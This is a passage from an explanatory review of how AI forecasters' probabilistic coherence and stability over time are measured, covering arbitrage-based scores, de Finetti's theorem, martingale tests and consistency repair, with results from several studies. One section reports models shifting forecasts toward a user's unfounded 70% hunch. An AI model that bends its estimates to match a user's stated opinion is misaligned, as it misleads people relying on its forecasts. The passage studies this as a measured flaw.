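
with a tiny constant under the square root to avoid dividing by zero. A value above 0.129 counts as a violation, because such a forecaster would exceed it only about 1% of the time.

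### Profit per unit staked

Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and limit the size of the bets instead. A whole bet on an event costs its stated probability and pays 1 if the event happens. A trader can also sell bets, collecting the price and paying out if the event happens. Against the forecaster that gives both sides 60%, the trader sells half a bet on each and collects 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. Exactly one side wins, so the trader pays out 0.50 and keeps 0.10.

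For larger sets of events, let *pᵢ* be the stated probability of event *i* and *bᵢ* the trader's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. In each possible outcome, let *xᵢ* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The trader's profit is the sum of *bᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *pᵢ*) over all the events. The trader chooses stakes whose sizes add up to at most 1 so that the worst-case profit is as large as possible. This is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly.

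In the stock example from earlier, the model's probability for "a small fall or a small rise" was 3.34 percentage points higher than the sum of its probabilities for the two separately. The solution is for the trader to buy a third of a bet on each separate event and sell a third of a bet on the combined one. The payouts cancel in every outcome, so the trader keeps a third of the discrepancy, about 0.011.

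The guaranteed profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. Andrews and Sarkar show that to make the whole set coherent, at least one forecast must change by at least this amount, and none has to change by more. Changing 60% and 60% to 50% and 50% moves each forecast by 10 points, which matches the profit of 0.10.

The three measures can rank violations differently. The table applies them to three pairs of forecasts for an event and its negation.

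| Stated probabilities | Profit against the market maker | Frequentist measure | Profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 0.010 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.041 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 89% and 1% | 0.057 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The sum is off by 10 points in both the first row and the last, so the linear program scores them as equally bad. But a forecaster that gives an event an 89% chance of happening and a 1% chance of not happening has in effect put the chance of it not happening at both 11% and 1%, an elevenfold difference. The other two measures penalize this heavily, so they are better if someone will use the forecasts to judge small risks. Profit per unit staked is easier to interpret because it is in percentage points.

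### De Finetti's theorem

A set of stated probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes could have produced all of them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins money from someone whatever happens. In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the theorem behind these measures, which is that a set of stated probabilities is coherent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

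No set of bets is certain to win against a coherent forecaster. If all its probabilities come from one distribution, every bet at those prices has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, but a set of bets that won in every outcome would have a positive expected profit. The other half of the theorem is harder to prove but more useful to an evaluator, because it shows that any incoherence, however complicated, leaves some set of bets that is certain to win.

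Andrews (2026) argues in *Revealed Rationality* that this makes the linear program a complete test. If the largest guaranteed profit is zero, no further test of the same answers can find them incoherent. Checking only selected rules can miss incoherence. Suppose three candidates are running, only one can win, and a forecaster gives each of them 50%. Any two of these forecasts are compatible, so comparing candidates in pairs reveals no problem. But the three add up to 150%, and a trader who sells a third of a bet on each candidate is sure to make at least 0.17.

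The test is complete only for the events the evaluator asked about. Adding events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it, so a forecaster that passes the test with ten events may fail when an eleventh is added.

The program also has to consider every possible combination of outcomes, and thirty unrelated yes–no events have more than a billion. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) describes a series of partial tests that starts with pairs of related statements, then moves to groups of three, and so on. Each step is manageable, but checking a whole set for coherence is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large set. The complete test therefore suits small, tightly structured sets of events, and an evaluator with thousands of varied questions still has to choose which groups to test.

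### How inconsistent are AI forecasters?

The earliest forecasting results, from 2023, are now mainly of historical interest. Fluri and colleagues counted a pair of answers as a strong violation of the negation rule if the two probabilities added up to more than 20 points above or below 100%. GPT-3.5-turbo strongly violated the rule on 52.6% of pairs, and GPT-4 on 10.9%. For Bayes' rule, which connects two conditional probabilities, the rate fell much less, from 68.6% to 58.8%.

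The researchers took this as a sign that complicated checks might keep finding failures as models improve. But the two rates aren't comparable, because for Bayes' rule the researchers took the square root of the discrepancy before applying the same cutoff of 0.2, so a discrepancy of just over 0.04 counted as strong. Paleka and colleagues introduced their measures partly to replace such ad hoc scales with a common unit.

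The researchers used the new measures to test several models on 500 sets of questions for each rule. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, did badly. The table shows the percentage of sets on which a trader could have made a profit of at least 0.01.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% |
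| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% |
| And/or | 65% | 57% |
| Conditional probability | 41% | 66% |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% |

The consequence rule probably has the lowest rates because it only sets a limit. The paraphrase results are more worrying because changing only the wording of a question moved the forecast enough to count as a violation more than half the time. For forecasts near 50%, that threshold is roughly 10 points.

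Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, later ran the checks on Qwen3-8B, using questions that resolve by 2028. The average profit across the rules was 0.031, compared with about 0.06 for o1-mini, though on different questions. After the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to forecast accurately, the average fell to 0.026, but violations of the negation rule, the simplest one, grew from 0.043 to 0.063, so a model can get worse on some rules even when its average improves.

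The most thorough recent test is by Andrews and Sarkar, who compared 15 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini from 2026. They chose two stocks on each of 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, for a total of 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, they gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, but not its name, and asked it to forecast the next day's return.

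The test divides the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, where "large" means at least about one standard deviation. There are 14 ways to choose some but not all of these ranges. Each choice is an event, such as "a small fall or a large rise", and the model gave each event's probability in a separate session. Because there are only four basic outcomes, the linear program can check every constraint that coherence places on the 14 probabilities.

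The study collected 365,100 forecasts, about 95% of them from one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers used this model to study the effects of different prompts. They chose it partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials.

Average profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the forecasts for a typical stock-day coherent would therefore have required changing some of them by about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 for Mistral. Even GPT-OSS-120B wasn't fully coherent, since a trader could have made at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The models gave their answers to four decimal places, so rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005.

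Brier scores for the same forecasts ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit, but only 32 did in Brier score. A consistency test can therefore distinguish models with far fewer questions than an accuracy test, although it distinguishes them only by their consistency. The narrow range of Brier scores is probably also due to the task, since nobody can predict the next day's share prices much better than by using historical frequencies.

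### What changes the score?

Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when events were more closely linked. Adding questions about combinations of two stocks' returns to questions about each stock separately raised the average guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the profit in the basic test. Part of any such rise is automatic, because extra events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it. They therefore also compared sets of eight events that differed only in how closely the events were linked. Profit was still higher for the closely linked sets, by 0.0010 for events involving two stocks and by 0.0021 for events involving two days.

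Adding information to the prompt had mixed effects. Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent. It became much less coherent when it had to calculate those frequencies itself and then adjust them using its judgment, perhaps because it calculated or adjusted them differently in each session. Coherence also fell when the prompt named the company, and fell much more when it included a recent headline. Many practical systems search for news before they forecast, so a test without news may make them look more coherent than they are in use.

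Irrelevant remarks increased incoherence even more. The researchers added one of seven short notes from the person asking for the forecast, and six of them increased it significantly. In one note the person mentioned drinking coffee that morning, and in another that their phone battery was at 70%. The note with the largest effect came from someone who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The largest effects raised the profit about tenfold. A model that moves every answer towards 70% will become incoherent, because an event and its negation can't both be 70% likely.

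As mentioned earlier, averaging repeated answers helped only a little. Fluri and colleagues found something similar with older models. When they asked exactly the same question four times, randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations they had seen with reworded questions. Most of the incoherence in both studies is therefore stable, and evaluators can't remove it by asking again.

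Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt reduced its incoherence far more than any other change. Incoherence fell nearly to zero, and what remained was about the size of the rounding error. Asking about an event and its negation together also helped, but asking about two events with a weaker logical connection increased incoherence. The model seems able to forecast coherently when the prompt shows how the questions fit together, but it doesn't infer those connections from a single question.

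### Does the score describe the model or the prompt?

The same model can thus look almost perfectly coherent or ten times worse than usual depending on the prompt, so a score describes the model and the prompt together. Andrews and Sarkar say that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs in any meaningful sense. They ran the prompt experiments on only one model and have not shown that their ranking of the 15 models would hold under a different prompt. The best and worst scores differ by a factor of a hundred, so the models at the extremes would probably keep their places, but models with closer scores could easily swap.

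More generally, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) write in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a consistency violation shows either that the model's underlying beliefs are incoherent or that the method of measuring them is unfaithful. They tested a version of Alibaba's Qwen on questions that take two steps to answer. Answering the whole question correctly requires getting the second step right, so once the model has the answer to the first step, it should be at least as confident about the second step as it was about the whole question.

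One study measured a model's confidence by asking each question 16 times and counting how often the answers agreed. On 31% of the questions, the model broke the rule that it should not be more confident about a whole question than about its easier second step. When the model stated its confidence directly, the rate was only 4.9%, but this was because it was nearly certain of almost everything, and a forecaster that always says 100% can't break the rule. On a different test, the model's stated confidence in a question's various answers should have totalled 100%, but the total was off by more than 500 percentage points on average.

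Matta and colleagues attribute the 31% to the model itself. They propose that an evaluator can attribute violations to the model if the measurement method gives the same result when a question is reworded. Their sampling method fails this test, since its confidence scores changed by an average of 16 points between paraphrases. So by their own standard, some of the violations may come from the method. They add that this makes little practical difference, because the numbers are unusable as probabilities either way.

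Dragonevskiy found a similar ambiguity when testing small models on simple facts. Within one question format, the median guaranteed profit was low for all four models (zero to 0.024). But when the same statement was posed as a yes–no question in Russian and a true–false question in English, a trader could make an average of 0.15 against the smallest model and 0.06 against the largest. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities, but the median profit was between 0.43 and 0.48 on mountain heights and river lengths, which it knew less well. The maximum for a pair of statements is 0.5. The model was also nearly certain of most of its answers, so part of its apparent coherence within a single format came from overconfidence.

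Some of the failures in that study were unrelated to the models' knowledge. In one format, the letter for an answer option was also the first letter of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the recorded answers, and Dragonevskiy had to discard the whole first run.

A prompt can also improve a model's results on one consistency check while worsening them on another. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. An evaluator who had tested only negation would have concluded that the new prompt made the model more consistent.

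The right way to ask for forecasts depends on how people will use them. Andrews and Sarkar used separate sessions because different users ask their own questions and never see one another's answers. A bank that always requests a full table of probabilities in one prompt would learn more from testing that prompt, though it would still have to check whether one table agrees with the next. Andrews recommends giving the model the same role throughout a set of questions, describing each question in several ways, and counting any disagreement between the answers as a violation. This makes the score depend less on one choice of words and reflects how users will word their questions differently.

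## Should a forecast stay stable over time?

A forecaster that keeps its forecast unchanged when important news arrives, just to look steady, is ignoring evidence, so stability isn't a virtue in itself. Movement is a fault only when it is predictable, because it then violates the martingale property, which requires today's forecast to equal the average of tomorrow's possible forecasts.

### The martingale property

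This requirement follows from the law of total expectation. Let A be the event, and let *s* stand for each piece of news that might arrive by tomorrow (including no news). If *s* arrives, the forecaster will say P(A if *s*). Its expected forecast is therefore

sum of P(*s*) × P(A if *s*) = sum of P(A and *s*) = P(A)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the second holds because exactly one *s* will arrive. P(A) is today's forecast, so the expected future forecast equals the present one.

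The property limits the average change in a forecast, but the forecast can still rise more often than it falls. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the example of a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. Suppose he has a 10% chance of making one in each of the last three weeks. His chance of winning is 0.9³, or 72.9%. After a week without a gaffe it rises to 81%, and after a gaffe it drops to zero. The forecast has a 90% chance of rising in the first week, but its expected value is still 0.9 × 81%, or 72.9%. A forecast that rises slowly for weeks may therefore be rational.

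### How much should a forecast move?

Augenblick and Rabin found a simple way to check the size of a forecaster's revisions without knowing the news or what it meant. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in a forecast, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast probability. This uncertainty is also an honest forecaster's expected Brier score. For a rational forecaster, average movement equals the average reduction in uncertainty.

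To see why, let *p* be the present forecast and *p*′ the next one. Because the average of *p*′ is *p*,

average of (*p*′ − *p*)² = (average of *p*′²) − *p*²

*p*(1 − *p*) − average of *p*′(1 − *p*′) = (average of *p*′²) − *p*²

The right-hand sides are the same, so expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty at every step. When the question resolves, the forecast becomes 0 or 1 and no uncertainty is left. Total expected movement is therefore *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the first forecast.

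Suppose a forecast starts at 50%, moves to 80% or 20% when a poll comes out, and then resolves. The first move adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the sum of squared changes. From 80%, the final move adds 0.2² if the event happens, which it does four times out of five, and 0.8² if it doesn't. The average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16, and it is the same from 20%. The expected total is therefore 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.5 × 0.5.

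The table shows what happens if the poll justifies a forecast of 80% or 20% but the forecaster reacts differently. The movement at resolution is the Brier score of the last forecast.

| Forecast after the poll | Movement after the poll | Average movement at resolution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 5% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.385 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
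| 50% either way | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster that overreacts moves too much, and the one that underreacts moves too little. The forecaster in the last row ignores the poll but still gets the right total, because its forecasts are the same as those of someone who never saw a poll. Its error does show up in the Brier score, which is 0.25 for its last forecast when 0.16 was achievable.

A forecast can also move too much because the forecaster forgets old evidence, or too little because the forecaster clings to an old opinion. A calibration check can fail to reveal the first problem. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster that bases every forecast on only the latest signal. Its probabilities match the true frequencies, so it is well calibrated, but its forecasts keep changing without ever becoming more certain.

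### Why one question isn't enough

In the poll example, a rational forecaster's total movement averages 0.25, but on any single question it is either 0.13 or 0.73. It is therefore hard to judge from one question whether a forecaster is rational, unless the movement is extreme.

Augenblick and Rabin imagine a voter whose forecast for an election goes from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. The squares of these changes add up to only about 0.21, though the forecast looks erratic. They prove that for a rational forecaster who starts at 50%, this total exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. Reaching 2.69 would take seven or eight swings between 20% and 80%.

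There is no such cutoff for too little movement. Suppose the politician has 100 days left and an even chance of getting through them without a gaffe. If he makes no gaffe, a rational forecast climbs from 50% to 100% in tiny steps, and its total movement is only about 0.003. A stubborn forecaster that happened to drift towards the right answer could produce the same path, so detecting stubbornness requires many questions. On 200 independent questions that all start at 50%, a rational forecaster's movement should total about 50, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that it will fall between 14.6 and 85.4 at least 95% of the time, whatever kind of news arrives.

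### Rewarding small revisions

It might seem sensible to give AI forecasters a bonus for stability, but this would reward them for ignoring evidence. Suppose an evaluator adds the square of the latest revision to the Brier score. A forecaster said 50% yesterday, and today's news has convinced it that the right answer is 80%. If it reports *p*, its expected penalty is

(*p* − 0.8)² + 0.16 + (*p* − 0.5)²

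The expected penalty is lowest at 65%, so the forecaster does best to report only half of the change in its belief. An honest report of 80% has an expected penalty of 0.25, the same as not revising at all. If the evaluator weights revisions any more heavily, ignoring the news has a lower expected penalty than reporting it honestly. If the outcome will never be known and the evaluator can only reward forecasters for revising less, the best strategy is never to revise.

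A forecaster that holds back in this way becomes predictable, because one upward revision predicts another. If it moves halfway towards its real belief each day, it will say 65% today and 72.5% tomorrow, even if nothing else happens.

### Do people move too much or too little?

The economists Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) found this pattern in about 1,200 revisions that professional forecasters made between 1978 and 1982. The forecasters absorbed news slowly, which would fit a dislike of large, rapid changes, since such changes can make a forecaster look inconsistent.

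Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, calls a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. Nobody can easily list all that information, so he tested a weaker condition that uses only the forecaster's own past forecasts. If those forecasts are efficient, earlier revisions should not predict later ones. He ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. The revisions were positively correlated in 50 of them, which means the forecasters were underreacting.

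Forecasting tournaments show the opposite. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, so moving a lot seems to be a personal trait. In sports markets on the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were about equal after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

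The strength of the news may explain part of the difference. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone who updates a geopolitical forecast every few days sees mostly weak evidence. Unlike anonymous tournament players, professional economists also have reputations to protect, which gives them a reason to avoid sudden reversals.

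### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, adapted the idea to language models that reason before they answer. They compared the belief a model expressed earlier in its reasoning with the belief it expressed later, and fitted a straight line across many questions:

change in belief = *M* × prior belief + constant + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. For a rational reasoner it should be zero, because the starting belief should not predict how that belief will change. If *M* is positive, high probabilities tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, so reasoning strengthens the model's original opinion. The researchers call this belief entrenchment. If *M* is negative, high probabilities tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

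They tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Maverick, in three domains: forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, debatable opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept papers at a machine-learning conference. They ran each model three ways: with no special instructions, told to think critically, and told to favour its prior belief. When models reasoned alone, step by step (known as chain of thought), the score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and instructions. The three exceptions were all in paper review and, oddly, all came from models told to favour their prior belief.

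The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. With a score of 0.037, a forecast that starts at 80% will on average change by about 1.9 points more than one that starts at 30%. This effect is small, but it comes from a single reasoning step and can build up over a long chain. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the overall average, from 0.075 to 0.072.

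When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, and none of the 18 differed significantly from zero. The entrenchment in forecasting therefore seems to depend on how the model reasons.

On the forecasting questions, setups with Martingale Scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. With chain of thought, the fitted Brier score was slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at 0.04. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so these systems were at best barely better than that, and the link may not hold among good forecasters. Because the comparison is between setups, it also can't show that reducing entrenchment would make a particular forecaster more accurate. He and colleagues found no such link for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy measure of a paper's quality. The link can't be tested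 on the r/ChangeMyView opinions, which have no answer key.

The score also measures only how forecasts change between steps of reasoning, with no new outside evidence, rather than over days of news. It misses some predictable movement because the regression includes a constant. A model that raised every forecast by ten points would get a perfect score of zero, even though its changes would be easy to predict.

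### When another model reads the beliefs

In that study, GPT-4o read the models' reasoning and estimated how strongly they believed each answer. The models didn't state a probability at every step themselves. GPT-4o's estimates correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.72 and 0.88 with those of two people who each checked about 20 problems. The agreement is reasonable, but the estimates clearly contain errors.

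These errors matter more than they might seem to. If a reading of the prior belief is too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, and the belief will appear to have retreated. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that independent errors with variance σ² give even a perfectly rational reasoner a negative slope:

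*M* = −σ² / (variance of true beliefs + σ²)

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points across questions and the readings have an error of 5 points, the slope is about −0.038. The average forecasting score in He and colleagues' study is the same size but positive. If the errors in that study were independent, the real entrenchment was probably worse than reported, and noise may have caused some of the negative debate scores.

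Noise also adds 2σ² to the expected movement at every step, so a rational forecaster appears to overreact. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran a small forecasting system twice on the same questions with the same news available, and its answers differed by 0.06 on average. Rerunning that system every day for 70 days would produce at least 0.25 of movement without any news, which is as much as a forecast that starts at 50% should move by the time the question resolves.

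Akke's group corrects for this by using an earlier reading of the belief, whose error doesn't affect the change being measured. On a simulated rational reasoner, the correction moved the slope from −0.035 to 0.002. An evaluator should remove the noise when the goal is to learn how a model weighs evidence. But Augenblick and Rabin suggest that large random errors may themselves be a fault worth detecting, and these errors affect anyone who acts on a single forecast.

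### How do AI forecasts respond to new evidence?

With the correction in place, Akke and colleagues found that models overreacted to new results rather than becoming entrenched. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to find the best chemical recipe or protein variant by choosing experiments over ten rounds. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each ingredient or setting was to be in the best combination. After each round of results, these beliefs moved too far on average, and they moved about three times as much after the first round as after later ones. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier study, in which models reasoned without new data, because a model could become entrenched while reasoning and still overreact to new results.

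Evidence on how models respond to news is weaker. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) paired Metaculus questions with news articles to make 1,613 tests, and compared how six small models and the human crowd changed their forecasts. They concluded that the models changed theirs too little. The best model matched the direction of the crowd's change (up, down or none) only 35% of the time, though this rose to 49% in another version of the test that asked only for the direction.

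The models may appear to update too little partly because of the study's design. They answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to register a change of a few percentage points. They also usually saw only one article, while the crowd had been following the story since the question opened. The crowd is also an imperfect standard, since people can update their forecasts too much or too little.

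Lu and Zhang's tests on real news show a different problem. Without any articles, one small model gave 500 events an average probability of 33%. With articles, the average rose to 49%, although only 15% of the events happened, and the model's Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. News can justify raising any one forecast, but a forecaster shouldn't expect reading the news to raise its average by 16 points. The Martingale Score's constant can hide this kind of uniform drift. Telling the model to give more weight to base rates and to keep fewer articles brought the average down to 39%.

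Newer models at least tend to revise their estimates in the right direction. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave 15 model setups, some using GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, short descriptions of everyday scenes and then one sentence that made a conclusion more or less likely. All 15 moved their estimates the right way on average, by 16 to 29 points. When the sentence began with "Someone said that", 13 of them moved 2 to 9 points less. Discounting hearsay is sensible, but asking for five weighted estimates instead of one also reduced the movement in some setups, by as much as 14 points, and that shouldn't matter. Jhang doesn't say how far the estimates should have moved, because the scenes have no correct probabilities.

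None of these studies followed a leading AI forecaster through weeks of real news until its questions resolved. Using existing theory, an evaluator could do this by saving each day's forecasts and comparing their total movement with the initial uncertainty. The evaluator would first need to measure the noise by running the system twice on the same day.

### Drift without any news

A forecast can also drift when a model simply answers the same question repeatedly. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked small language models the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the models' earlier answers still visible. The usual test of repeat stability starts each attempt afresh. The models learned nothing new about the question, so the average probability of each option should have stayed the same. In the paper's main example, the probabilities drifted for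 roughly the first five answers and then settled.

The researchers reduced the drift by starting the list with answers the model had given in separate sessions, and reduced it further by training the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones. But stable answers weren't necessarily good ones. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but only 50% when the researchers used its long-run answers from an unaided list. Starting the list with five answers from separate sessions reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%, but the model's calibration error on those questions rose from 0.13 to 0.20.

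## Does repairing inconsistent forecasts make them more accurate?

Consistency repair means changing a set of forecasts after they are made so that they don't contradict each other. If the forecasts are incoherent, the right repair will improve the set's total score whatever happens. But it can make an individual forecast worse, and the guaranteed improvement is often tiny.

### The dominance theorem

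De Finetti proved this for squared errors, and *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proved it for a much wider class of scores. The theorem applies to any finite list of events when an evaluator scores each forecast with the same continuous, strictly proper scoring rule and adds up the penalties. Continuous means that a tiny change in a forecast never makes the penalty jump. The Brier and logarithmic scores both qualify.

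Under these conditions, for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome. If a set is already coherent, any other set has a higher total penalty in at least one outcome. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) describes later proofs that don't require the total penalty to be a sum of separate scores.

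Predd and colleagues give an example with two events, where the first can't happen without the second. Suppose the events are a football team winning the World Cup and surviving the group stage. Forecasts of 95% and 55% are incoherent because the team can't be more likely to win the tournament than to survive the group stage. Forecasts of 60% and 90% would have a lower total squared error in all three possible outcomes.

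| Outcome | 95% and 55% | 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The team wins the World Cup | 0.205 | 0.17 |
| It survives the group stage but doesn't win | 1.105 | 0.37 |
| It goes out in the group stage | 1.205 | 1.17 |

The simplest case is a pair of forecasts for an event and its negation. In the earlier example of two candidates, changing the forecasts from 60% each to 50% each lowers the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50, whichever candidate wins.

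If a forecaster says 90% for the event and 30% for its negation, the best repair takes 10 points off each.

| Outcome | Forecasts | Error on the event | Error on its negation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 90% and 30% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| The event happens | 80% and 20% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| The event doesn't happen | 90% and 30% | 0.81 | 0.49 | 1.30 |
| The event doesn't happen | 80% and 20% | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.28 |

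The total falls by 0.02 in both cases. But if the event happens, the forecast for the event itself gets worse, because 90% was closer to the truth than 80%.

### The geometry of the repair

The proof is easiest to see on a graph, with the forecast for the event on the horizontal axis and the forecast for its negation on the vertical axis. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). Coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them, where the two probabilities add up to 1. A forecast's total squared error is its squared distance from the outcome that occurs.

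The repair moves the forecast to the nearest point on the line, which mathematicians call its projection. The path to the nearest point meets the line at a right angle, so the original forecast, its projection and either outcome form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras's theorem,

(original forecast to outcome)² = (projection to outcome)² + (original forecast to projection)²

The repair therefore lowers the total squared error by the sum of the squared changes to the forecasts, whichever outcome occurs. In the example, it changes each forecast by 0.1, so the total squared error falls by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.

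With more events, the coherent set contains all the weighted averages of the possible outcomes. For three rival candidates, it is a triangle with one corner for each winner. The nearest coherent point may be on an edge or at a corner, where the angle can be more than 90 degrees, so the gain is at least the squared distance. Predd and colleagues extend this inequality to other scoring rules by replacing squared distance with a more general measure called a Bregman divergence.

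The size of the guaranteed gain is thus known before any question resolves. If the forecasts for an event and its negation add up to 1 + *s*, the total gain is *s*²/2, or *s*²/4 per question. Repairing a 10-point discrepancy improves the score by 0.0025 per question, slightly less than the gap between second and fourth place on FutureSearch's leaderboard. Repairing a one-point discrepancy improves it by only 0.000025.

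Repair can improve accuracy substantially when several models share the work. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), an AI system was used to forecast which of four sectors would produce the year's largest stock-market launch by an American AI startup. It sent each sector to a different specialist model, without telling any of them that the four sectors covered every possibility. Their probabilities added up to 250%. The distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities was 0.749. If exactly one sector wins, switching to that set will lower the total squared error by at least 0.56 (0.749 squared), or 0.14 per question.

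### Limits of the guarantee

Making forecasts coherent can also make them less accurate. Suppose the forecasts are 60% that an event will happen and 60% that it won't. Keeping the first and changing the second to 40% makes them coherent, but the total error becomes 0.32 if the event happens and 0.72 if it doesn't, compared with 0.52 before in either case. The only coherent forecasts with a lower error in both cases give the event a probability between about 49% and 51%. An incoherent forecaster can also beat a coherent one who is badly wrong. In the even race, 60% for each candidate did better on average than 90% and 10%.

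The guarantee also never applies to one chosen question. Kato (2026) proves in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that without outcomes, no way of changing the forecast for an uncertain event is certain to improve its expected Brier score, however many related answers are available. This is because the original forecast might have been exactly right. If the event in the example really has a 90% chance, changing the forecast to 80% raises its expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.10, which is worse. The repair still helps overall because the forecast for the negation goes from 20 points too high to 10, but no one could tell from the two forecasts alone which one was wrong.

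A repair that improves accuracy by one measure can reduce it by another. In one of Kato's examples, a forecaster gives three rival options 60%, 60% and 10%, and their real chances are 60%, 20% and 20%. The nearest coherent forecasts by squared distance are 50%, 50% and 0%. These have a better Brier score, but on average they are further from the real chances in percentage points. Under log loss, the 0% forecast would also incur an infinite penalty if the third option happened, which has a 20% chance. The repaired forecasts pass every coherence check, so an evaluator can't detect these problems by checking coherence again.

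Finally, the repair must use the right constraints. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives two candidates 40% each because a third has a 20% chance. Someone who forgets the third candidate would repair the forecasts by raising both to 50%. That lowers the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50 if either of the two wins, but raises it from 0.32 to 0.50 if the third does. The expected total rises from 0.48 to 0.50, so the repair makes a correct forecast worse. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) states this condition for language models. Its main guarantees assume that the correct probabilities satisfy the constraints, and weaker ones cover cases where they almost do.

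Kotawala saw signs of this problem in practice. He or she collected 1,876 groups of related questions from Polymarket and from data published by Paleka and colleagues, and divided the questions in each group among four language models. Projection improved the Brier score for negations, for "A and B" questions, and for sets of options of which exactly one would happen (*p* < 10⁻¹⁵). For "A or B" questions, the gain was only 0.0027 and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.07). Kotawala attributes this weaker result to a few groups whose recorded outcomes contradicted one another. The incoherence remained when the models were allowed to look things up, when they were told that the options formed a complete set, and when another model was asked to combine the answers.

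### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve forecasts by repairing their inconsistencies. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, writes related ones, and asks a language model to forecast each one separately. It then treats the forecasts as market prices, calculates the consistent prices to which a profit-seeking trader would move them, and returns the new price for the original question.

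Repaired forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. ArbitrageForecaster combines the first two forecasts to give about 55% for the original question, and the last two to give about 65% for the first paraphrase. The researchers therefore also applied the repair to its own output, up to four times. They tested only three of their ten rules, mostly one at a time, because using all ten would have required 49 model calls per question for one round and cost about $2,500 per question for four.

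The table shows the results of one round with GPT-4o-mini on questions written from news articles. The violations are average trading profits, so lower is better in every column.

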